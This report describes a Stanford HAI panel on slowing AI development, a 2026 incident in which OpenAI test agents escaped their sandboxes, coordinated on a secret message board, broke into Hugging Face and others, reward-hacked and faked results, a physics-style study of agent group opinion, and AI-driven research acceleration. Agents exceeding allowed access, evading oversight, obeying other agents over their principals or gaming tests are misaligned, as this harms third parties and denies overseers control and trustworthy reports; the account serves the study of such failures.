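# The Stanford HAI Debate on Whether AI Development Can Be Slowed

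## What was the Stanford discussion, and what prompted it?

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) is a research institute founded in 2019. Its stated mission, according to the Hoover Institution, is to improve people's lives through research, teaching and policy work on AI. On 22 September 2026, HAI published *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, an account of a panel discussion among three Stanford professors. That summer, AI systems belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had broken into another company's computers. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for ways to control the speed of AI development, and the head of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had called for a slowdown.

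### The panel and its questions

The discussion is part of a new HAI series, "Prompt Response", which is meant to bring evidence and the views of several disciplines to fast-moving developments in AI. Russell Wald, HAI's executive director, moderated. Surya Ganguli, an associate professor of applied physics, is a senior fellow at HAI. Diyi Yang, an assistant professor of computer science, is a faculty affiliate. Rob Reich, a professor of political science, is an associate director and senior fellow at HAI. His research combines political theory, social science and computer science, and he is currently interested in AI governance, according to Stanford University's *AI and the Future of Work*, a notice for one of his talks.

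Stanford HAI framed the conversation with four questions. Can people lose control of AI systems? Should companies develop them more slowly? Who gets to decide how much risk is tolerable? Is there a kill switch, meaning a way to stop a running AI system quickly and completely when it behaves dangerously?

The panelists agreed that AI systems' abilities are growing faster than the science that would explain them, while economic and geopolitical pressures make it hard to slow down. Their proposals included independent testing, greater transparency, systems designed for safety from the start, public oversight, and far more people and money to study how AI behaves. Most of these would help the science catch up without changing the speed of development, though a public overseer or a rule requiring testing before release could affect both.

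Wald opened with the incident at OpenAI, in which a group of AI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Yang pointed to the scale of the coordination among the models, Ganguli to how young the science of interacting models is, and Reich to what looked like deliberate deception. Reich drew on reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published after the incident. METR published its report on 26 August, so the discussion took place in the four weeks between then and HAI's article.

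### Pausing and slowing down

HAI introduced the discussion by describing a race among AI developers and between the United States and China that makes "a simple pause increasingly difficult to imagine". A pause is only one way to slow AI down, and much of the argument in 2026 depended on distinguishing it from the others.

A *pause* is a halt to the training of more capable models, for a set time or until a condition is met. The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, whose signatories called for a halt of at least six months to the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. A *slowdown*, which AI companies also call "pacing", is a deliberate reduction in how fast AI capabilities grow, without a halt. A company keeps training models but spends longer on each step, for example to do safety work or to let outsiders check that work.

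A person can support slowing AI development but oppose pausing it, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay that outlines possible legislation, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues in the same paragraph for slowing it down.

The proposals of 2026 mostly concern *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time. As the technology advances, a rule written for frontier models will cover different systems from one year to the next. Many of the recent worries concern *agents*, AI models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. A person can read a chatbot's bad answer and ignore it, but an agent may take hundreds of further actions based on its own mistake before anyone checks.

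### June and July 2026

The debate over the speed of AI development was under way before OpenAI's incident became public. In June, Anthropic published research on recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. The company reported that its Claude models were already writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase, and that the world had no tools for deliberately pacing this acceleration if it kept compounding. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Fortune reporter Nolan (2026) describes the publication as an early alarm.

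OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to protect itself against new capabilities. Until then he had been a leading advocate of fast development.

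On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reprinted it in full the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories argue that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict well how much this will speed up progress, but capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, so society may need the option of buying time. No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its competitors would keep going, and the means of slowing everyone at once do not exist yet. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to create "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI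 development".

That is a request for the ability to slow down. The signatories did not ask in July for any company to slow down, and many would have refused to sign a statement that did. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that 1,134 people signed on the first day, all of them employees of companies that build frontier models. Of these, 267 signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that evening on the code-sharing site GitHub. By 2 August, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324.

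The signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its head of safety Saachi Jain, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims match what its developers intend.) Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. Thezvi noted one conspicuous absence, Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX. The same post carries a count that Andrew Trask made on the evening of 28 July, which sets the signatures against the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn:

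| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

These shares are rough because LinkedIn figures include sales and office staff as well as researchers, and Trask counted within hours of publication. But they show that almost half of the first day's signatures came from one company, whose leadership had been making the same case since June. The signatories' seniority is better evidence of concern across the industry than their number.

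Signers also had different views about what should happen next, including four who work at OpenAI. Leo Gao wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Micah Carroll thought an international slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, might soon become urgent. A colleague who signed as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping". Dean Ball, the fourth, did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but signed because he thought a plan should exist in case it is.

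The wording let all of them agree to prepare without agreeing on how bad the danger is, which thezvi counts as skill. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, approved of the sentence about capabilities outrunning control but thought the rest "softpedaling". He argued that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement with how much the bridge could do for commuters. Soares also doubted that security measures and oversight, two of the things the letter would allow time for, could restrain machines that were seriously improving themselves. If he is right, the extra time will help much less than the signatories hope, whatever tools the government helps to build.

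The US government was already holding some models back that summer, although hardly in the way the signatories had in mind. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. These decisions followed few published rules and applied to the release of finished models. A company can keep training a stronger system and using it internally while it waits for permission to release its last one, and the employees' letter was about that internal work.

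### Amodei's September essay

Pressure on the companies grew in early September. In a letter of 4 September, posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of what they described as the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety urged the companies to work together on pacing. They called such coordinated efforts "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe caused by a rush to build highly capable systems before anyone has solved alignment. Days later, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns*.

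Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. It went further than the employees' letter because Amodei wanted companies to slow the growth of capabilities now. Two developments had changed his mind. Since about the start of the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. And in the OpenAI incident, a group of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, though the damage was small. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presents this as his own worry and does not explain how he reached the figure. His claim that less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including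 at Anthropic, is better supported, since Anthropic had published an account of its own.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and asked governments to require it of the other companies.
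2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this raises legal difficulties, so the companies would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments as far as they can, given how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

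The steps need not happen strictly in this order, and Amodei expected some to be much harder than others. The evaluators matter to all three, because a company's promise to go slower is worth little if nobody outside the company can see whether it is being kept.

The essay explains why Amodei, who thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, has changed his mind. Models at that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little about the dangers of later models from the extra time. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the behaviour that worries researchers, so researchers can now study it. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The case for slowing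 down therefore depends on whether alignment researchers would use the time well, and the essay offers Amodei's judgement on this more than proof.

Amodei writes that a coordinated approach would let developers do this work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A limit that binds every company equally tends to preserve their current ranking, which benefits a company near the front. He acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that favour it. This possible self-interest is no reason to dismiss the danger, but it does mean that the details of any limit, and who sets it, deserve as much attention as the warning.

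Altman and Musk soon joined the call, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic and Microsoft Researchers Weigh Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The same article shows that the premise was still in dispute. At a Harvard panel two days after the essay appeared, Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, put the probability of artificial general intelligence at zero and said that forecasts of superintelligence ignore how science has progressed. Whether or not Archer is right, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had done so without general intelligence.

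### HAI's autumn programme

HAI returned to the subject on a larger scale on 28 October with a day-long conference, *Confronting Our AI Future: Hope, Fear, and the Choices Ahead*. In its announcement, HAI described a "profound wave of anxiety" about AI and people's doubts about their own worth. The speakers considered how decisions about governance, work and education could spread the benefits of AI more widely. HAI published its report on the conference, *AI's Future Is Still a Choice*, on 18 November.

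The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, a senior fellow at HAI, said there that he had "never seen such a gap between the capabilities and what's actually on the ground". He was describing the gap between what AI can do and what people have so far done with it, whereas the September panel had described a gap between what AI can do and what scientists understand about it. Slowing frontier AI development would give society time to narrow both gaps, but a government or company worried mainly about unused capabilities has less reason to want a slowdown than one worried about systems nobody can explain.

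That month, HAI also announced $3.5 million in new research funding for seven teams to apply AI in medicine, science, law and education. The September panelists had instead asked for far more investment in understanding how AI behaves.

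## What did OpenAI's agents do, and can the behaviour of agent groups be predicted?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It meant each agent to work alone on its own task, without access to the internet. Hundreds of agents instead found ways to reach one another and the internet, shared what they learned, and searched other companies' computers for answers. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, that no person directed them to do this.

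### The incident

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. The tasks are very difficult, and some may have no known solution. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what a model can do, and therefore which safeguards it needs before release, so these agents had fewer safeguards than the models OpenAI's customers use. Most of the activity came from agents running on an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part.

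The cooperation had started two months earlier. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Over the next few weeks, agents turned an internal service into a message board, where they also told one another how to reach the internet. In early July their traffic brought the service down. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, incidentally wiping the messages, and the company resumed testing. By 8 July an agent stuck on its task had posted a new request for help, other agents had found it, and they were using the board again.

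On 9 July an agent looking for ExploitGym solutions broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. It found none, but it gained a base for later attacks. The agents turned to Hugging Face on 10 July, and over the following days they ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. From 13 to 19 July they also broke into part of OpenAI's own research network. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. A team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access, in late May, but the company discovered the attack only after a security alert on 19 July. It disclosed its part two days later. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or customer data.

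Estimates of how many agents took part differ. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) gives roughly 700. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which summarises the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, gives about 1,200 for the week of 7 to 13 July. The inquiry also found that agents had worked together for days to pass off cheating as genuine success.

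The agents divided the work among themselves. Some looked for weaknesses, others looked for passwords, and others coordinated the group. They offered their expertise in exchange for help, and some described the group as a "swarm" or a "collective". When one agent asked the rest to hold back while it prepared its next step, others waited for its signal.

The agents coordinated imperfectly. They got in the way of one another's work, and at least one complained that others were ignoring its requests to pause. Some read the message board, judged its contents unethical and did not take part. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and invited the group to agree or object, and another told it not to. A few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Agents in very similar circumstances ended up on opposite sides, so a prediction about the group would have to allow for a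 good deal of chance.

### Four causes

OpenAI identifies four behaviours that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and readiness to adopt other agents' goals.

*Reward hacking* is scoring well on a task through a shortcut that its designers did not intend. OpenAI gives the example of a boat-racing game from about ten years ago, in which an AI player repeatedly collected the same targets instead of finishing the race. Most of the shortcuts that current models take are still simple, such as finding the answer on a public website, but more capable models find more elaborate ones. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had helped to produce the research model and found that agents were increasingly searching for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools. Training had reinforced this behaviour, which may have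 made the model more likely to repeat it in July.

The agents' attack on Hugging Face began as an attempt to look up answers, and it did not improve their scores. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they wrongly expected the grading to require more, so they continued for days. OpenAI calls this a failed case of *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how its developers will grade it and acts on its conclusions.

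The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. As the agents reasoned more, some pursued riskier strategies. OpenAI's response is to reward models in training for recognising a broken or impossible task, and then asking for clarification or stopping. The 93% figure supports this remedy but does not show that it will work. An agent that has solved its task has no reason to ask for help, so unsolved tasks would dominate the discussion even in a group that never broke into anything.

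OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of legitimate training. It trains some agents to delegate work and talk to one another, and the habit seems to have carried over to agents working alone. Typically, an agent left a note for its own later use, another agent found it, and both could then exchange messages in the same place. Agents pooled the computing power of many separate runs this way, and one could continue working on a problem where another had stopped. The more severe forms of this communication became more common during a training run, long before the attack.

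Finally, the agents adopted one another's goals with little scrutiny. One agent stopped because it recognised that it was about to do unauthorised harm to Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as permission and carried on. Some agents set their own tasks aside altogether and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group.

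An agent can cheat or refuse to give up while working alone, and a company can look for both habits by testing one agent at a time. Unauthorised communication and the spread of goals appear only when agents can affect one another, so a test of a single agent would have missed them. These two behaviours made the cheating far more effective.

OpenAI also blames its failure to extend the protections on its public products to all its internal tests. In a measurement OpenAI designed after the incident, running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym by more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI already knew which behaviour it was looking for, so the measurement gives less assurance about forms of cooperation that nobody has seen yet.

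### Three reactions at Stanford

Stanford panelist Diyi Yang pointed out that researchers had documented reward hacking well before July. She considered it new that hundreds of agents had worked together in complex ways for an extended period. According to Stanford HAI, she thought this showed how little researchers understand the incentives that shape the collective behaviour of AI systems. METR's records support her point that the individual misbehaviour was familiar. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results.

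Surya Ganguli argued that a group of interacting models is a different scientific problem from a single chatbot, because interaction can create "whole new emergent properties". An emergent property belongs to a group without belonging to any of its members, as a traffic jam does. Ganguli expected monitoring to matter more as models improve and their interactions become more complicated, and he described the science of such "LLM societies" as only beginning. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT.)

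Experimental evidence for emergence in this sense predates the incident. In a 2025 study in *Science Advances*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language-model agents repeatedly settle on names for things. *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (Bülbül, 2026) summarises the results. The agents arrived at shared conventions without a central authority imposing them. The group developed strong preferences that no agent had shown at the start, so a developer would not have found them by examining each agent separately. A committed minority could also change the convention once it was large enough.

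Rob Reich was less worried about the coordination than about what looked like deliberate deception. Because there is also no mature science that could explain how frontier models behave, he said, "I think we have genuine cause for concern". His worry is harder to resolve with more testing, because deception can corrupt the test results.

Bülbül warns against assuming that an agent's words mean the same thing as a person's. An agent that writes "I trust you" may not experience trust. The same caution applies to Stanford HAI's description of agents that appeared to "collude" and even "self-sacrifice". But the deception is no less serious for a company that relies on a test score, because a false result misleads the company whether or not the agent intended anything in the human sense.

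### An experiment with 9,600 groups

Ganguli suggested that the field may need a new physics of agents, and HAI's article links the remark to *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), a paper he co-wrote. The researchers posed the same short questions to 9,600 simulated communities of agents and recorded how the agents' opinions changed as they talked. Each community usually had 32 agents, all running on the same one of four small language models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3n-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B or Llama-3.1-8B.

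Half of the design tests whether talking helps agents find the truth. The researchers reduced each of 40 competition mathematics problems to a choice between two answers. Every agent saw the worked solution to a different problem, which gave it some expertise of its own. The other half concerns matters of opinion. The agents agreed or disagreed with 20 political statements, such as "Stricter gun control laws would reduce violent crime rates", while speaking for a person with a given age, income, political outlook and temperament. The researchers based these profiles on real people.

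Before each run, the researchers laid out a network of ties. A friendly tie meant that an agent received the other's messages under a heading for sources it tends to agree with, and an unfriendly tie put them under a heading for sources it tends to disagree with. Agents without a tie never heard from each other. The discussion then went through the same steps in every round:

1. Each agent answered the question five times, and the average of its answers, from −1 to +1, became its opinion for that round.
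2. It wrote a message of two sentences giving its position and its best reason.
3. The agents to which it had ties received the message.
4. Each agent read its new messages and answered the question again.

This went on for eight rounds. The agents had to answer without reasoning first, and they saw only the latest messages. The researchers kept only questions on which the agents changed their answers when asked repeatedly, because a group that is certain from the start has nothing to discuss. The results therefore describe quick judgements on contested questions.

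### The rule for changing an opinion

To predict these discussions, El and colleagues adapted the Ising model, which physicists devised in the 1920s to explain magnetism. In that model, each atom is a small magnet that points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. In the adapted version, agents replace the atoms and the two answers replace the two directions.

Write *s*ᵢ for the opinion of agent *i*, which is +1 or −1. The tie between agents *i* and *j* is *J*ᵢⱼ, which is +1 if friendly, −1 if unfriendly and 0 if there is none. Each agent also has a bias *g*ᵢ, its own leaning on the question before it hears from anybody. The researchers define the total pressure in the group, which corresponds to energy in physics, as

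E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ *J*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ − Σᵢ *g*ᵢ *s*ᵢ

The pressure is low when friendly agents agree, unfriendly agents disagree and each agent follows its own leaning. The ½ is there because the double sum counts every pair twice.

Now hold all the other opinions fixed and consider agent *i* alone. The part of E that depends on its opinion is −*s*ᵢ*f*ᵢ, where

*f*ᵢ = Σⱼ *J*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ + *g*ᵢ

This quantity is the *field* on the agent, the combined pull of its neighbours and its own bias. If the agent chooses +1, its part of the energy is −*f*ᵢ, and if it chooses −1 it is +*f*ᵢ. The difference is 2*f*ᵢ. In statistical physics, the odds of the lower-energy state over the higher one grow exponentially with that difference divided by the temperature T:

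P(+1) / P(−1) = e^(2*f*ᵢ/T)

Since the two probabilities add up to 1, it follows that P(+1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*f*ᵢ/T)).

Neighbours may matter more or less than an agent's own bias, so the researchers multiply their pull by a number β, the *coupling*. They also absorb the factor of 2 into β and the bias, which gives the form they use for their predictions:

*h*ᵢ = β Σⱼ *J*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ + *g*ᵢ  and  P(+1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*h*ᵢ/T))

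T is now the *social temperature*, the amount of chance in the agents' choices. When it is very high, an agent picks either answer about half the time whatever its neighbours think. When it is very low, the agent almost always goes where the field points. (It has nothing to do with the "temperature" setting that makes a language model's wording more or less random.)

Suppose an agent with a bias of 0.2 and a coupling of 0.5 has three friendly neighbours with opinions +1, +1 and −1. The opinions add up to 1, so the field *h* is 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. At a temperature of 1, the agent chooses +1 with a probability of 67%, compared with 55% if it had no neighbours. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability rises to 80%. If the neighbour with opinion −1 were unfriendly, its opinion would count in favour of +1, raising the field to 1.7 and the probability at temperature 1 to 85%. Physicists who leave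 the factor of 2 in the formula would get 80% and 94% from the original field of 0.7 at temperatures of 1 and 0.5, so readers need to know which convention is used to interpret a field or a coupling.

A single coupling proved too crude because it makes an unfriendly neighbour repel exactly as strongly as a friendly one attracts. The researchers therefore used three couplings: one for the effect of having any tie, one for the extra effect of a friendly tie and one for the extra effect of an unfriendly tie. They estimated the couplings and the biases from how agents changed their opinions on half of the questions, and kept the other half for testing.

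### Indifference, polarisation and consensus

El and colleagues describe the state of a group with two numbers. *Net opinion* is the average of all the opinions. *Conviction* is the average of their squares, which is high when agents hold firm views in either direction. If half of the agents are at +1 and half at −1, net opinion is 0 and conviction is 1, and the group is polarised. If half are at +0.2 and half at −0.2, net opinion is still 0 but conviction is only 0.04, and the group is indifferent. In a consensus, conviction and the size of net opinion are both high.

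Most groups started out indifferent. With each round of discussion, indifference became rarer and consensus more common, for all four models and both kinds of question. The researchers set the boundaries between the three states separately for each model and kind of question, so that each state covers about a third of the observations. As a result, only movement between states is informative, and "consensus" can mean different things. Gemma's groups had to be nearly unanimous on mathematics, with a net opinion above 0.994. GPT-4o-mini's groups needed only 0.375 on politics, which a group of fully convinced agents reaches with a majority of about 69%.

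The fitted rule gives a reason for the growing conviction. The researchers ran it at 41 social temperatures from 0.05 to 20 and measured how much the size of the majority fluctuated. It hardly varied at high temperatures, where chance kept the group near an even split, or at low temperatures, where the group stayed locked in one arrangement. It varied most at an intermediate *critical temperature*. The real groups correspond to a temperature of 1, which was below the critical temperature for every model and kind of question. Below the critical temperature, a group cannot stay undecided, because once a few neighbours agree, the field on each of them becomes stronger. This makes them less likely to change their minds and increases their influence on everyone else.

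The strengths of the ties explain why the groups tended towards consensus more than lasting division. A split can sustain itself only if unfriendly agents repel each other about as strongly as friendly ones attract. The total weight of a friendly neighbour ranged from 0.99 to 3.03. The weight of an unfriendly one was never above 0.73, and it was clearly negative, meaning repulsive, in only one of eight cases. In six of the eight, agents moved slightly *towards* the opinions of sources they had been told they usually disagreed with.

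On the mathematics problems, this pull towards agreement helped. With every model, more groups switched from the wrong answer to the right one than the reverse, and the gains were strongest for Gemma, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen. The researchers found that friendly neighbours with the correct answer had a stronger pull than those with the wrong one. Their rule does not explain why, because it leaves out the content of the messages. This may be because a convincing reason is easier to give for a correct answer, particularly to an agent that has not worked through the problem itself. Llama's groups also drifted away from one of the two answer labels for reasons unrelated to mathematics. The share choosing that label fell from 39% to 16%, although each label was correct equally often.

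Political statements have no correct answer to pull a group towards, and here three of the four models drifted to the right. The researchers used 12 statements, evenly divided between those where agreeing is the left-leaning position and those where it is the right-leaning one, so that a general habit of agreeing could not produce the result. The share of groups with a right-leaning majority changed as follows:

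| Model | Before discussion | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | slightly lower |

GPT-4o-mini's groups leaned left at the start and still moved right, so a model's initial opinions do not show which way a discussion will move them. Twelve statements are too few to establish that AI agents generally drift to the right, but they do show that discussion can move a group in a direction nobody chose. The finding is therefore relevant to companies that let agents check one another's work.

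### How good are the predictions?

El and colleagues compared their rule with simpler ones on questions not used to fit it. Most agents keep their opinion from one round to the next, so a rule that always predicts "no change" is right most of the time but misses every change. To correct for this, they averaged four scores, for agents that changed to +1, changed to −1, stayed at +1 and stayed at −1. A rule that copies each agent's current opinion then scores 50% when predicting the next round. The table shows the results for two of the eight combinations of model and question, on networks that were also not used to fit the rule. A "whole discussion" forecast predicts all eight rounds from the agents' initial opinions.

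| Prediction rule | GPT-4o-mini, politics: next round | GPT-4o-mini, politics: whole discussion | Gemma, mathematics: next round | Gemma, mathematics: whole discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent changes its mind | 50.0% | 64.0% | 50.0% | 62.2% |
| Each agent follows its own bias | 48.9% | 48.9% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| Agents follow the group's average | 59.2% | 57.2% | 72.7% | 68.3% |
| Ising-type rule, one coupling | 75.6% | 67.1% | 59.7% | 59.2% |
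| Ising-type rule, three couplings | 86.3% | 77.2% | 80.8% | 68.4% |

The rule with three couplings came first in every such comparison. It scored between 75% and 86% when forecasting the next round and between 61% and 77% when forecasting a whole discussion. It also did well on regular grids and other kinds of network that the researchers had left out of the fitting. But its lead depended heavily on the case. For GPT-4o-mini's political discussions, knowing which agents were connected made a great difference. For Gemma's groups on mathematics, a rule based only on the average opinion forecast the whole discussion almost equally well. The simpler rule did better there on ordinary accuracy, which doesn't correct for agents that keep the same opinion, with 84.2% against 81.5%.

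The rule predicts the pattern across many groups better than the outcome for any one group. It reproduced how often groups kept their majority, lost it or remained split, with an average error of about 3 percentage points on mathematics and 5 on politics. However, when the researchers ran the same agents on the same question and network four times, the runs often ended differently. Measuring the starting opinions better would not remove that uncertainty, because it comes from randomness in the agents' answers. Knowing the pattern across many groups is enough for an insurer, but a company about to start one large group of agents would want to know whether that group will be an exception.

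### From votes to break-ins

The models in the experiment are small, but El and colleagues also tested a group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The rule predicted their next opinions with a score of about 80% on mathematics and 82% on politics. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the Hugging Face incident, where their actions surprised OpenAI even though the model's votes in the experiment were fairly predictable. Model size is therefore not the main difference between the two situations.

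The difference is that the simulated agents had two options, both known to the researchers in advance, while OpenAI's agents had tools and days of time, and could try things nobody had listed. The simulated agents also communicated through a fixed network and forgot everything but the latest messages. In July, OpenAI's agents built their own network, rebuilt it when OpenAI wiped it, and used it to share discoveries, coordinate their work and keep notes.

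The content of the messages matters even more. In the voting experiment, a message counts as one neighbour's support for one side, and a single dissenter has little effect on a large majority. But if an agent on OpenAI's message board posted a discovery that worked, every reader could use it immediately, even if few had believed in it before. The course of the incident depended on a handful of such discoveries. A rule that averages opinions cannot represent them, and the researchers say their method's main limitation is that it loses the content of messages.

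The main experiment also has all the agents update their opinions at the same moment, unlike real agents. When the researchers let GPT-4o-mini agents reconsider at random times, they had to modify the rule, and the modified version did only one to two percentage points better than assuming that no agent ever changes its mind.

The simulated agents gave weight even to sources they had been told they usually disagreed with, much as OpenAI's agents in July accepted instructions from strangers on a message board. Language models may generally go along with whatever they read, which would explain both, but answering a quiz question and attacking a company's servers are too different for the similarity to prove it. El and colleagues propose experiments that would come closer to an answer. Researchers could cut a tie between agents or change a message and check whether the rule predicts the effect,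 give the agents a memory, or let them choose whom to talk to. Nobody has yet published a comparable rule for agents with tools and long tasks, so developers still have to run a thousand such agents together to find out what they will do.

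## Is AI speeding up its own development?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, but agents like them also do a growing share of the work of building new AI models, including writing code, running experiments and tracing faults in training runs. If better models make that work faster, AI could start to improve more quickly without any company deciding to speed up.

The idea that AI could speed up its own development goes back to at least 1965. That year Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, as Salvaggio recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*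 (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later popularised the term *recursive self-improvement* for this process.

Good's argument leaves open how hard each improvement is to find. Suppose people need 12 months to build one generation of models, and each generation doubles the speed of research. The next generations take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, so any number of generations would arrive within 24 months of the start. But if each generation also needs twice as much research as the one before, the two effects cancel out and each generation still takes 12 months. Much of the current dispute is about which case is closer to the truth.

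AI companies disagree on what counts as recursive self-improvement. Some count any help that AI gives in improving models, while others count only work that AI does entirely by itself, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). In the same article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because programmers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

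People use the term loosely, which makes it easy to confuse three claims: that AI writes most of a company's code, that AI speeds up the company's research, and that AI improves itself without people. Each can be true while the next is false, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Who writes the code

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, before the employees' letter. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The share had passed 90% by the autumn, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, cited in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

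But an 80% share of the code does not imply an 80% share of the research. Anthropic divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering, which covers code, infrastructure and running training, and research, which covers deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Most code belongs to engineering. Counting lines also gives ten thousand lines that draw charts far more weight than a one-line change to how a model learns.

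People also write more code when it takes less effort. If engineers wrote as much as before and Claude added four times that amount in tools nobody would otherwise have built, Claude's share would be 80% even though it had taken over none of the old work. Anthropic's engineers have handed over much of their old work, and one employee reported having written no code for about five months. But some of the code is extra, such as the more than 800 fixes Claude made to a class of errors in April. The supervising engineer thought that job would have taken a person four years, and nobody would have done it by hand.

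The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company admits that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even so, Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase implies coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual researcher gets done.

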